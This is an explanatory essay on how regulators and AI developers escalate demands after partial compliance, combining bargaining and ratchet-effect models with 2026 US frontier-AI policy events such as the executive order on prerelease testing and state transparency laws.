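# Ratcheting of demands after partial compliance in AI regulation and contracts

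## What ratcheting is, and how to tell it from other tightening

Ratcheting, in regulation and in contracts, means raising a demand because the other side met an earlier one. The name comes from the mechanical ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Suppose a regulator asks a company to run one safety test before releasing a new AI model, to find out whether the model can help an amateur write malicious software. The company runs the test and sends in the results. Two weeks later, the regulator asks for three tests because the first went so smoothly.

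The second letter may be sensible, since three tests can catch things that one misses, but a developer that expects a second letter has a reason to refuse the first request, or to look less capable than it is so that the standard stays low. Economists call this holding back the ratchet effect. It would be especially damaging in the oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because governments get much of what they know about those models from the companies that build them.

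### The parties and their promises

In the story, the regulator is the demander, the party that sets a requirement, and the company is the target, the party asked to meet it.

Partial compliance means meeting only some of a demand, or meeting its literal terms without giving the demander everything it wanted. The company would have complied partially if it had run the test on last year's model, or sent a one-page summary when the regulator expected full results. A demander that then asks for the missing piece is repeating its original demand, not ratcheting.

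An assurance is a promise, stated or implied, that a target who complies will not face punishment or further demands. Much of the thinking about assurances comes from the study of threats between states. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that a target deciding whether to give in considers both whether the other side will carry out its threat if the target resists and whether it will leave the target alone if the target complies. They take the idea from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who in 1966 imagined someone ordering an opponent back a mile at gunpoint and promising "I won't try again for the second mile." Schelling thought that promise hard to demonstrate in advance, except through a long record of keeping one's word. Cebul and colleagues call such a record a reputation for restraint. They add that the power that makes a strong state's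 threats easy to believe also makes its assurances hard to believe, since little prevents it from demanding more.

The comparison with armies is imperfect because public authorities often have a duty to revise their rules, and no sensible legislature would promise never to ask anything more of AI companies. A regulator could still promise not to ask for more merely because the last request succeeded.

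A commitment is an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. The lecture notes *credible commitments* describe several ways to build one, including reducing one's own freedom of action and changing one's future payoffs. A regulator that writes "this is all we will ask" in its first letter gives an assurance. It makes a commitment if it signs a contract that requires it to pay the company for any second request within the year.

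American AI policy offers an example of an explicit written assurance that creates no enforceable right. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. But section 5(c) states that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a developer that relied on the assurance could not use the order to hold the government to it.

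### Who sets requirements for frontier AI

In the United States, most binding rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and review it every year. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws together as in effect a national standard, and notes that the European Union's AI Act uses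 a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Congress has not passed a frontier law. On December 4, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills under consideration.

Federal agencies have relied on voluntary arrangements, though the Commerce Department can also restrict exports. The National Security Agency decides which models the June order covers. In September the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility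 Accord* (2026) reports that an interagency Super Intelligence Force now coordinates federal policy.

Government customers set their own terms through contracts, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Developers also write rules for themselves in published frameworks, although those rules are becoming harder to distinguish from the law. Mondaq notes that OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to match the three state laws.

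### Tightening that is not ratcheting

In everyday English, almost any increase can be called a ratchet. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the bar for federal AI legislation had "ratcheted up a notch" when two new bills appeared. In the narrower sense, the target's compliance must cause the tightening, and much tightening has other causes.

In scheduled tightening, the demander announces the size and date of the increase in advance. If the regulator's first letter had asked for one test this year and three the next, the company could have worked out the cost of the whole program before agreeing to any of it. Tam's *United States*, an overview for AI developers and their business partners, gives two current examples: New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The Illinois governor signed that law in July 2026, which leaves developers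 well over a year to prepare for the audits. The White House Accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but a company can't plan around that statement because it doesn't specify a date or what the law would contain.

Evidence-driven tightening follows an incident or new knowledge of risk. If another company's model had broken into a hospital network between the regulator's two letters, a request for three tests from every developer would have little to do with how smoothly the first test went.

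California built its law partly to produce this kind of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. The law requires companies to disclose how they manage risk and gives public bodies ways to check those disclosures, so that later rules can be based on firmer evidence.

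A company that files an honest incident report may bring a stricter rule on itself, one that might never have been made if the company had kept quiet. In a sense, compliance caused the tightening. Whether this is ratcheting depends on what the demander learned. The tightening is evidence-driven if the demander learned something about the danger and would have reacted the same way to the same finding from a university laboratory. It is ratcheting if the demander learned that the company gives way easily or can bear more cost, and raised the demand for that reason. A company may not feel much difference between the two, and may report less for fear of either.

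### Three questions

The distinctions reduce to a test that any case can face:

1. Did the demand grow beyond its first statement?
2. Was the growth unannounced?
3. Would the growth have happened without the compliance?

Ratcheting requires yes to the first two and no to the third.

A recent case shows how the first question works. On December 3, 2026, administration officials met the companies that had signed the Accord, and the White House set dates for some of the promises in it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to aim for a board committee meeting by January 31, 2027. The deadlines add some burden, because a promise without a date is easy to put off. But the team, the auditor and the committee were all in the September text, so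 the case mostly fails at the first question. If the White House next asked for the right to read the auditor's findings, or to choose the auditor, the answer would change.

Outsiders can answer the second question only if they can read the first statement, and sometimes they can't. The administration finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered or who had access to it. If an agency makes what looks like a new request of a developer next spring, the framework may already have included it. The developer might know that, but nobody outside could tell whether the rise had been announced.

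It also matters who gave the assurance. In November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would make prerelease review mandatory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) describes a 30-day evaluation by the National Security Agency, which the agency could extend by another 30 days. If the bill passed, a developer that had joined the voluntary scheme in good faith would face a larger demand. But it was the president, not Congress, who gave the assurance against licensing. Gottheimer's stated reason for the bill, that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, also has nothing to do with companies having cooperated too readily. The episode would therefore show how little a president's assurance binds the rest of the government, rather than ratcheting by Congress.

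### Why the third question is hard

We can't directly tell whether compliance caused a new demand, because we can't observe what the regulator would have asked for if the company had refused. Where technology changes slowly, timing is a decent substitute. If the regulator asks for more a month after the company complies, and nothing else has happened in between, compliance is the likely cause. In AI, something else has nearly always happened. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models within three months. At that pace, a new model and a new reason for concern will probably arrive between any two demands made three months apart.

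The events of June 2026 show how hard it can be to tell ratcheting from other tightening. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The executive order, with its assurance against licensing, followed on June 2. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the capabilities of its new model, GPT-5.6, and on June 26, at the government's request, launched it only to a small group of partners. The broad launch was approved in July. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calls these events a stark contradiction of the order. The Center is an advocacy think tank and a sharp critic of the administration, but its chronology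 is useful even to readers who disagree with its judgment.

In the OpenAI case, it is fairly clear that the demands grew, though not in every respect. The order already provided for early access for trusted partners, so a staged launch was not wholly new. But a government request that holds back a public release goes further than anything in the order's text. The growth also appears to have been unannounced, at least on the public record.

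The June events show an assurance that gave developers little protection, but they don't settle the third question, whether anyone's compliance caused the new demands. OpenAI showed the government its model, and the government then asked for a slower launch. That sequence fits ratcheting, but it is also what one would expect from officials who had spent two months worrying about AI and hacking and had just seen another capable model. They might have made the same request of a company that had shown them nothing, had they learned of the model some other way. The Anthropic case is an even weaker example, because the Center doesn't identify an earlier demand that Anthropic met and was then penalized for meeting. The Center points instead to hostility between the company and the administration, and acknowledges that another administration might have restricted Mythos too.

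Comparing companies that complied with companies that refused would help identify ratcheting more than timing does. If a regulator eventually asks both groups for three tests, compliance did not cause the increase. If it asks only the companies that ran the first test for more, the suspicion of ratcheting is much stronger. Clean comparisons are rare in frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers and their models differ in what they can do. Records of why officials acted would also help, when they become public.

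### When the firm makes the demands

A firm can also be the one making demands. It can ask a legislature to delay a law, win the delay, and then ask for repeal. The legislature is then the target, and the same three questions apply. If the firm said at the start that it wanted repeal, the delay partly met a known demand. If it said it only needed time to prepare, and winning that time easily encouraged it to ask for repeal, the firm is ratcheting.

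A delay alone is weak evidence of ratcheting. In August 2025, Colorado moved the main start date of its AI law from February 1 to June 30, 2026, without otherwise changing the law's substance (JD Supra, *AI Legal Watch*, 2025). This delay would be the first half of the pattern only if firms had asked for it and then used it as a step toward a larger request.

The June executive order comes closer. An earlier draft asked for voluntary access up to 90 days before release and already included the disclaimer about licensing. In May the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning, reportedly to pass on a fear within the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing. The order Trump signed in June cut the window to 30 days.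 EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases.

The drafters included the disclaimer to head off an objection they expected, which is different from granting a request and then facing a bigger one. Nor was "the industry" a single party with a single opening demand, since Sacks was relaying the worries of some companies and others may have been content with the draft. Frazier and Rozenshtein nevertheless come close to treating the episode as ratcheting when they write that the real objection was to the government having any settled role at all. The case would look more like ratcheting if the companies that won the 30-day window came back to ask for ten days.

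## Bargaining models of escalating demands

A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying avoids the penalty. Schelling made this point about war in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), arguing that someone who expects pain whatever he does has no reason to obey. The promise not to make further demands after the target complies is therefore part of the threat.

A promise that compliance won't bring further demands is easier to make credible for some demands than for others. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compared ordering an opponent to stay put with ordering him to do something. An order to stay put has a built-in limit, and each day that the opponent obeys and nobody shoots confirms the promise. An order to go back doesn't specify how far, and an order to cooperate could mean almost anything. Much of what governments ask of AI developers resembles the order to cooperate.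 A developer that grants an outside evaluator a week of access can't tell from the request whether the next one will be for a month.

Schelling also described what he called salami tactics, in which a demand grows too slowly to provoke a fight. In his example, a child told to keep out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. In the simplest mathematical version of the problem, however, a demander who meets no resistance does not always demand more.

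### Why acceptance alone doesn't justify asking for more

*From Bottom of the Barrel to Cream of the Crop* (Tirole, 2016) studies relationships in which the people most willing to accept the terms are the ones who stay. In a shop, by contrast, the keenest customers often buy first, and the shop is then tempted to cut its price for the reluctant ones who remain. When a regulator makes demands, the companies that can't bear them leave. Those that remain can bear more on average than the original group, so one would expect the regulator to ask for more.

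*Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski 2023) restates Tirole's model as a series of demands. In each round, the demander names a demand, x. The target can accept, losing x for that round and moving to another, or quit for good, losing θ in that round and every later one. The target knows its own θ, but the demander knows only how likely each value is. F(x) is the probability that θ is below x. The demander gains π(x) from each accepted demand and nothing once the target has quit. If there were only one round, the demander would choose the x that maximizes π(x)(1−F(x)), its gain from acceptance multiplied by the chance of acceptance.

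Suppose a regulator demands that a company spend x million dollars a year on safety tests. The regulator values the tests at what they cost, so π(x) = x. The company would leave the market rather than spend more than θ million, and the regulator believes θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3. The company therefore accepts a demand in that range with probability (3−x)/2, and the regulator's expected gain is x(3−x)/2. The best demand is $1.5 million, which the company has a 75 percent chance of accepting.

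If the company accepts, the regulator learns that θ is at least 1.5, and its average estimate of θ rises from 2 to 2.25. However, its best demand does not change.

| Demand | Chance of acceptance at the start | Expected gain at the start | Chance of acceptance after the company has accepted 1.5 | Expected gain after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 1.13 | 100% | 1.50 |
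| 2.0 | 50% | 1.00 | 67% | 1.33 |
| 2.5 | 25% | 0.63 | 33% | 0.83 |

Suppose a regulator faces a hundred companies that it can't tell apart, and a demand of 1.5 drives out 25 of them. Raising the demand to 1.6 would gain an extra 0.1 from each of the 70 companies that could still bear it, or 7 in total, but lose 1.5 from each of the five that couldn't, or 7.5 in total. The 25 companies that have already left don't affect this calculation, because they would have refused 1.6 as well, so their departure doesn't help the regulator decide whether to go higher. In general, the gain and loss from a small increase are equal at the best demand x, so π′(x)(1−F(x)) = π(x)f(x), where f(x) is the density of targets on the edge of quitting.

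Gieczewski's proof sketch rules out the possibility that a company accepts a painful demand in the hope of a lighter one next year. If companies stayed because they expected a cut, the regulator would know the following year that every remaining company could bear the average of the two demands, and it would have no reason to cut below that average. Demands therefore never fall, and each company only compares today's demand with θ. The regulator's total gain is the sum of one-year gains, each of which is highest at 1.5.

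The result holds for any finite number of rounds, provided there is a single best demand to begin with. The regulator can't do better by binding itself in advance unless the company is more patient than the regulator. In that case, the regulator would like to promise very light demands in the distant future so that the company accepts heavy ones now.

Tirole's result implies that a rational demander who raises demands after compliance must have some reason beyond the target's acceptance of the earlier demand. It does not imply that ratcheting is rare. The model has one demander, one issue, a fixed θ and a known value for each demand, and real disputes often lack at least one of these.

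### Small shocks and creeping demands

Gieczewski adds fluctuations in the target's tolerance. For example, a rival's product launch or a bad funding round might make this year's tests slightly harder for a company to bear. The regulator makes its demand without knowing about the shock, but the company knows about it when it responds.

Suppose the regulator has established that θ is at least 1.5, and that the shock can make any demand feel up to 0.1 heavier or lighter, with every value in that range equally likely. A demand of 1.4 is safe, because even the worst shock makes it feel like 1.5. If the regulator asks for 1.41 instead, the company quits only if its θ is almost exactly 1.5 and the shock is almost the worst possible, which has a 1 in 6,000 chance of happening. If the regulator gives each year nine-tenths of the weight of the year before, it loses 14 when a company that would have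 met a demand of 1.4 every year forever quits, so the expected loss is about 0.0023. The gain from the higher demand is 0.01, more than four times the expected loss.

Doubling the increase to 0.02 would double the gain but quadruple the risk. As the increase gets smaller, the risk shrinks much faster than the gain, so a small enough increase is always worth making. Economists call the gain first-order and the risk second-order. Without shocks, the regulator has no such option, because any increase above 1.5 drives out companies in proportion to its size.

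Once the company accepts, the regulator can be a little more confident that θ isn't at the very bottom of the range, and the same calculation favors another small increase. Gieczewski proves that if the target ignores the future, demands keep rising until it quits. In the example, they would approach a level of at least 2.9.

This could take a very long time. For a version in which the demander learns about each shock after the fact, Gieczewski's slides from December 2023 include an approximate formula for the chance that the target quits in any one round:

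η · h · (1−δ)² / (hθ − δ)²

Here η is the largest possible shock, δ is the weight the demander gives to next year relative to this one, θ is the lowest tolerance any remaining target could have, and h is f(θ)/(1−F(θ)), the rate at which targets drop out as the demand passes θ. With the numbers above and a lowest remaining tolerance of 2, the chance is about 1 in 1,200 a year, and the demand rises by less than a thousand dollars a year on a base of about two million, which a company could tolerate for centuries. But if the regulator gives next year only half the weight of this one, the demand rises about 13 times as fast. Creeping demands are therefore a more serious worry when the officials who set them expect to leave office soon, or when companies' circumstances vary a lot.

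Demands need not rise smoothly. Suppose small developers would leave a market once compliance costs reached a fairly low level, while a few giants would tolerate much higher costs. The regulator raises its demands gradually, driving out small developers, until so few remain that it does better to lose the rest and jump to a demand aimed at the giants.

A regulator that can make binding promises may still drive a company out. In Gieczewski's model, the demander commits to whatever schedule of demands suits it best. Announcing a large increase for year 30 can hurt the regulator now, since companies near their limit may leave early when they see it coming. But if the company cares even slightly less about the future than the regulator does, that reaction fades to almost nothing for distant years, and the regulator's best schedule still ends with the company's departure. If the company is at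 least as patient as the regulator, the threat of early departures holds demands down, and the company may stay forever. Such a schedule would be scheduled tightening rather than ratcheting, and the company could plan for it, but the total demands could still exceed what the company can bear.

A demander that can't bind itself may still hold back for fear that the other side will leave. A company that sees a small unexpected increase in demands may conclude that much larger increases are coming and leave at once. This fear restrains the demander less when the company can't tell a deliberate increase from bad luck. If a round of tests takes two weeks longer than last year's, the company may not know whether the regulator asked for more or the tests went badly.

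The creep in demands depends on the demander's ignorance of the target's circumstances. Gieczewski notes that in Tirole's analysis, shocks the demander can see before it asks make little difference, and the slides recommend transparency about those circumstances. A company benefits if the regulator knows it is having a bad year, but not if the regulator learns exactly how much it could bear in a normal one. The advice is therefore compatible with the ratchet effect, in which companies hide what they can do. A target in Gieczewski's model also cannot hold back effort, since it can only accept or quit.

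Gieczewski marked the August 2023 draft as preliminary, and a 2025 CV still lists the paper as unpublished. The December slides keep the central result and extend it, under some conditions, to targets that can resist without quitting.

### Why sincere demanders come back

Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) gives reasons for renewed pressure that don't depend on unseen shocks. Pauly calls the tension between believable threats and believable assurances, which Cebul and colleagues also noted, the "assurance dilemma." He uses disputes over nuclear weapons programs to examine why states punish targets that have given in. The same reasons can lead a demander to use its threat again to get more.

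Demanders often attach several demands to a single threat. A target that meets only one of them gets no relief, because the penalty still applies to the others. Pauly borrows an illustration from a footnote of Schelling's, whose attempts to frighten one child into good behavior failed when another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." Similarly, if a government threatens to cancel a developer's contracts over both its safety testing and its terms of use, better testing alone won't save the contracts, so the developer may as well refuse both demands. Pauly's remedy is to give each demand its own penalty. He discusses bundling alongside insincerity because a demander looking for a pretext is less likely to bother separating its demands. But an honest demander can also bundle them out of habit or under pressure from interest groups.

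A demander may also lose control of its allies. Recruiting others makes a threat more severe, but some of the recruits may want more than the demander does. At Fort William Henry in 1757, a French general accepted the surrender of a British garrison and let it march away. France's Native allies, who had come for plunder and felt cheated by the terms, attacked the retreating column. AI developers face a similar problem when an agency rallies state attorneys general and members of Congress behind a request, because the agency can't promise that they will be satisfied when it is.

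Finally, a concession can change what the demander believes. A state that admits to a secret weapons program may convince its opponent that it is hiding another. Pauly compares the target to a suspect under interrogation, who sensibly admits only what the investigators already know. He therefore recommends that the demander first show the target how much it knows, so that the target can see that compliance will reveal little. This remedy is weak for frontier AI, because governments ask for test results when they don't have their own. An agency with a capable testing staff could use this approach more often.

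In Tirole's model, a company that accepts a demand reveals only that θ is at least 1.5, which is too coarse to do harm. If the company also had to hand over its accounts, and they showed that θ was 2.6, the regulator could demand 2.6 and be sure of getting it. That would be ratcheting, whereas a larger demand prompted by an alarming test result would be evidence-driven. Pauly's mechanism covers both cases. A developer might reasonably accept that test results can lead to stricter rules, yet insist that the officials who set testing requirements not see its financial information.

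### Concessions that weaken the target

Some concessions leave the target with worse options if it refuses the next demand. Pauly gives two examples. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it gave up its border fortifications along with the territory. After Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, its sugar industry came to depend on American buyers, and the US government used the renewal negotiations to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

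In the example with the regulator, this amounts to a rise in θ. Suppose that complying for a year raises every company's cost of leaving by 0.5. The companies that accepted 1.5 now have tolerances between 2 and 3.5, so the regulator's best demand rises to 2, and all of them accept it. Unlike Gieczewski's creeping demands, this increase carries no risk for the regulator. However, a company that foresaw the second demand might reject the first, because it would count the second as part of the cost of accepting.

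James Fearon and Robert Powell, among others, have modeled bargains of this kind between states. As Gieczewski summarizes their work, a target may comply even though it sees its position getting worse. The demander offers good terms early, which make up for bad terms later, and by the time the bad terms arrive the target is no longer in a position to fight. This can happen without private information.

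An AI developer can judge a concession by whether it would make the next demand harder to refuse. Handing over a report on last month's tests probably wouldn't, but giving the government a permanent copy of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) might, because the developer could no longer withhold the model by walking away. Rebuilding a product around a single government customer's needs has a somewhat similar effect to Hawaii's trade agreement, even if the customer never asked for it and the first few years are very profitable.

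### Reasons to resist and reasons to yield

Powerful states usually make demands of much weaker ones, which refuse surprisingly often. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes this to reputation. Future aggressors may see a target that gives in as easy to coerce, so it will comply only if the demander compensates for the damage to its reputation, either by asking for less or by offering something in return. Strong demanders tend to underestimate this damage and offer too little. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, also by Sechser, adds that power leads demanders to ask for more and accept a higher risk of refusal.

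Sechser's main illustration is the Soviet pressure on Finland in 1939. At one point Stalin's negotiators pointed at a map and repeatedly asked, "would you perhaps give up this island?" They were trying to find Finland's θ. The Finns understood this and refused to cooperate. The talks failed and the Soviet Union invaded. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died, and Finland ended up ceding more land than Stalin had first demanded.

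Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, who tested their argument in survey experiments, instead blame the weak assurances of powerful demanders. The two explanations are compatible, and both could apply to Finland, but they call for different remedies. Side payments can compensate a target for a damaged reputation, but they do little for one that expects the same demander to return next year, and Pauly criticizes Sechser's remedy on this ground. An AI developer's requests in negotiations can help show which worry motivates it. A developer concerned about its reputation would want the concession to be small or confidential, so that other governments don't demand the same terms. A developer that distrusts the demander would want a written limit on further demands and would gladly publish it.

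Refusing a demand is not always wise, even for a target that cares about its reputation. The argument for refusing goes back at least to Thucydides, who has Pericles warn the Athenians that if they yield to Sparta, they "will immediately be confronted with some greater demand." Game theorists formalized the warning in the 1980s by showing that a weak defender can gain from fighting early challengers if later ones then believe it is strong. Treisman, in *Rational Appeasement* (2004), replies that these models leave out the resources that fighting uses up. Even Pericles, in the same speech, urged the Athenians to abandon their farmland to the Spartans to keep enough troops to hold the empire.

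Treisman's model has a defender who faces two challengers in turn. Suppose each challenger wants to take something worth 1.5, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. The defender has an 80 percent chance of being strong, in which case it would keep the prize if it fought. A weak defender would lose the prize even if it fought. Fighting the first challenger would exhaust even a strong defender, so it could save only half of the second prize.

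If a strong defender fights the first challenger, it comes out 0.5 ahead, but it would then lose 1 to save only 0.75 by fighting the second. The second challenger anticipates this and attacks. If the defender gives in to the first challenger instead, it has enough strength left to make fighting the second worthwhile. The second challenger then faces an 80 percent chance of a damaging defeat, so it holds off, and the defender keeps the whole 1.5. Giving in also doesn't harm the defender's reputation, because both strong and weak defenders would do it.

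The argument depends on fights being expensive relative to the defender's means, so it fits a startup that can afford one major lawsuit better than a company whose large legal department could contest many demands. It also concerns a series of different challengers, whereas in ratcheting the same demander returns. Treisman points out that yielding can make sense even against a challenger with unlimited aims, as long as each demand is limited, because yielding postpones the fight and preserves the means to deter others. This is a good reason for a developer to pay for one extra test, but a poor reason to hand over model weights, because that would leave the developer weaker for the next fight.

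### What quitting means for an AI firm

In the models, quitting is a single irreversible act. An AI firm can refuse a demand in several ways, none of which fully fits the models.

Leaving a market is the closest match to exit in Tirole's model. The cost of leaving, θ, is roughly the profit the firm would have made there, so a developer with most of its customers in one country can tolerate heavy demands from that country's government and much lighter ones from others. But a firm that leaves can return if the rules change, so leaving is less final than in the model.

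A firm that refuses a government contract loses the revenue but usually remains within reach of the same government's regulators. The government can then raise θ by threatening to penalize firms that refuse. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 for refusing would raise the best demand from 1.5 to 1.75 and cut the chance of refusal from 25 percent to 12.5 percent, even though the government offers nothing in return. Assuring a firm that it can decline a contract without suffering elsewhere would therefore protect it from larger demands as well as from the penalty.

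Sechser compares coercion between states to the bargaining that precedes a civil trial, in which both sides know a trial would be costly and uncertain and use the prospect of one to get better terms. But of a firm's options, suing is the least like quitting, because the firm goes on dealing with its regulator during the case and afterward. The firm may also win an order that stops the regulator from making the same demand again, which would give it the kind of commitment the regulator couldn't or wouldn't offer.

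A threat to quit restrains a demander more when the demander would lose more by it. In the worked example, the regulator gets nothing if the company leaves. If the company's presence were worth an extra 1 to the regulator, whatever tests the company runs, the best demand would fall to 1, which every company accepts. If the regulator instead valued the company's departure at 0.5, the best demand would rise to 1.75. A military that depends on a developer's model therefore has reason to ask for little. An agency that would be partly content to see the model withdrawn can ask for a good deal more, and may be willing to let the developer leave if it threatens to.

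## Economic models of standards that rise with performance

Most regulated firms can respond to a demand by staying and performing below their ability, which the target in Gieczewski's model cannot do. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* traces the idea to 1950s studies of Soviet planning. A factory that met or beat its production target got a higher one for the following years, so its manager had less reason to try hard.

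Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current results to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. In the paper's model, a manager weighs a bigger bonus now against higher targets later. But Weitzman took the rule for raising targets as given and did not explain why a planner would follow a rule that discourages work.

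*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; journal version 1985) explains why a planner would demand more from a factory that performs well. The planner makes no promises about future terms and each year sets the best terms it can with what it knows. It doesn't know how productive a factory is until high output reveals that the factory's costs are low. The planner's best choice is then to set terms that take away the factory's profit. The factory foresees this and may produce less from the start. The paper notes the same pattern outside central planning, as when an efficient typist is given too much to type.

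### A two-year example

Suppose a regulator sets a basic safety standard and rewards any company that exceeds it in year one. Exceeding the standard costs a low-cost company 1 a year, and the company weighs a cost next year at 0.9 of the same cost this year. If the regulator fixes the standard for both years, the company will exceed it in year one for a reward of 1.

Now suppose the regulator will make the higher level compulsory in year two if it sees the company reach that level in year one. Volunteering costs the company 1 now and 0.9 later, so it needs a reward of 1.9. A regulator that offers 1.5 gets no volunteers and may wrongly conclude that the higher level is too expensive. If the higher level stayed compulsory forever, the reward would have to reach 10.

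| What the company expects in year two | Reward it needs to volunteer in year one |
|---|---|
| The standard stays at the basic level | 1.00 |
| The standard rises only if the company volunteers | 1.90 |
| The standard rises for certain if the company volunteers, and with a 50% chance if it doesn't | 1.45 |
| The standard rises whatever the company does | 1.00 |

The bottom row shows scheduled tightening. The company bears the extra 0.9 whether or not it volunteers, so the increase doesn't affect that decision. A regulator can therefore plan steep increases without causing a ratchet effect, as long as companies believe the schedule doesn't depend on their performance.

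### Hiding among weaker firms

In the model of Freixas and colleagues, a factory is either strong or weak, and the planner pays it a lump sum plus a bonus for each unit of output. A weak factory has no reason to misrepresent itself, because the planner will leave it with no profit next year whatever happens. A strong factory can copy the weak one's output. It then loses some profit this year but keeps some next year, because the planner still won't know how strong it is. It always copies if this year's loss is small enough, never copies if the loss is large enough, and copies some of the time in between.

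The planner can respond with a larger bonus, which makes idling more expensive. In an example where costs rise with the square of output, a strong factory always reveals itself if the bonus is at least

s · √(δ / (1 − r))

Here s is the value of a unit of output, adjusted for the social cost of raising the money to pay for it, δ is the weight on next year, and r is the weak factory's productivity as a fraction of the strong one's. With δ at 0.9, the planner must pay 1.34 times s if the weak factory is half as productive as the strong one, and 3 times s if it is 90 percent as productive. Telling similar factories apart is expensive and gains the planner little, so it may do better not to try. It can also identify the strong factory by offering terms in year one that only a strong factory would accept. This shuts out the weak factory, even in some cases where the planner would have kept both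 running if there were only one year.

Real firms come in more than two kinds. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985; journal version 1988) let costs take any value within a range and found that hiding becomes even harder to prevent. Suppose a project would cost a firm $10 million if its managers made no effort, and that saving e million dollars takes effort they value at e²/2 million. If the regulator pays a fixed price in year one, the firm keeps whatever it saves, so it does best to save $1 million and finish at $9 million. A slightly less efficient firm, which starts from $10.1 million, finishes at $9.1 million. In year two the regulator sets a price that just covers cost and effort, which is $9.5 million for a firm that finished at $9 million and $9.6 million for one that finished at $9.1 million.

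The better firm can reduce its effort slightly and finish year one at 9.1. It loses 0.1 in savings but avoids effort worth 0.095, so the pretense costs it only 0.005. In year two it receives 9.6, finishes at its usual 9 and makes a profit of 0.1, which is worth 0.09 in year one, or 18 times what it lost. For a pretense one-tenth as large, the ratio would be 180. Laffont and Tirole prove that no payment scheme in year one can lead every firm to reveal its cost. When the range of possible costs is narrow, even the best scheme leaves many different firms performing alike.

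Laffont and Tirole's firm may quit in either year, so a more generous reward can attract firms that could collect it and then leave. In the two-year example, a reward of 1.9 would also attract a firm whose cost of going beyond the standard is 1.5. That firm could earn 0.4 after costs and leave before the higher level became compulsory.

Gieczewski distinguishes ratchet models from models of quitting by noting that the agent in a ratchet model can't leave permanently. This distinction is too simple for Laffont and Tirole's model, but the two settings do differ in what the demander learns. A firm's performance can reveal its cost exactly, which makes a higher demand profitable, whereas acceptance in Tirole's model of quitting can't. Excessive demands drive out targets that can only accept or quit, but a firm that can underperform may stay and look less able than it is. A regulator that judges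 its demands by whether companies leave will miss this underperformance.

### Car makers and emission standards

When a regulator wants an industry to invent something, successful research can lead to a stricter rule. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao 1988) models this problem for car makers. According to the summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller 2006), the regulator in the model can't commit to a standard in advance and doesn't know how much the industry could achieve. If the industry makes its research decisions jointly, it invests too little, because the regulator would learn from a breakthrough that a stricter rule is affordable and might relax the existing rule after poor results.

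Puller cites analysts who claim that car makers delayed emission standards for several years in the 1970s by deliberately slowing their research. California adopted requirements for zero-emission vehicles in 1990 but postponed them several times because few such vehicles were commercially feasible. Neither case proves that firms held back, since difficult technology would also have caused delays.

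Firms may also underinvest to win relief from an existing standard. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, gives the example of the fuel economy standards Congress set in 1975. Car makers petitioned for relief in 1984 and 1985, and the government granted it only as the affected model years began. In Kleit's model, a firm can improve its product early at low cost or late at high cost. If it has done little by the deadline, enforcement becomes so expensive that a government concerned with overall welfare would rather relax the standard.

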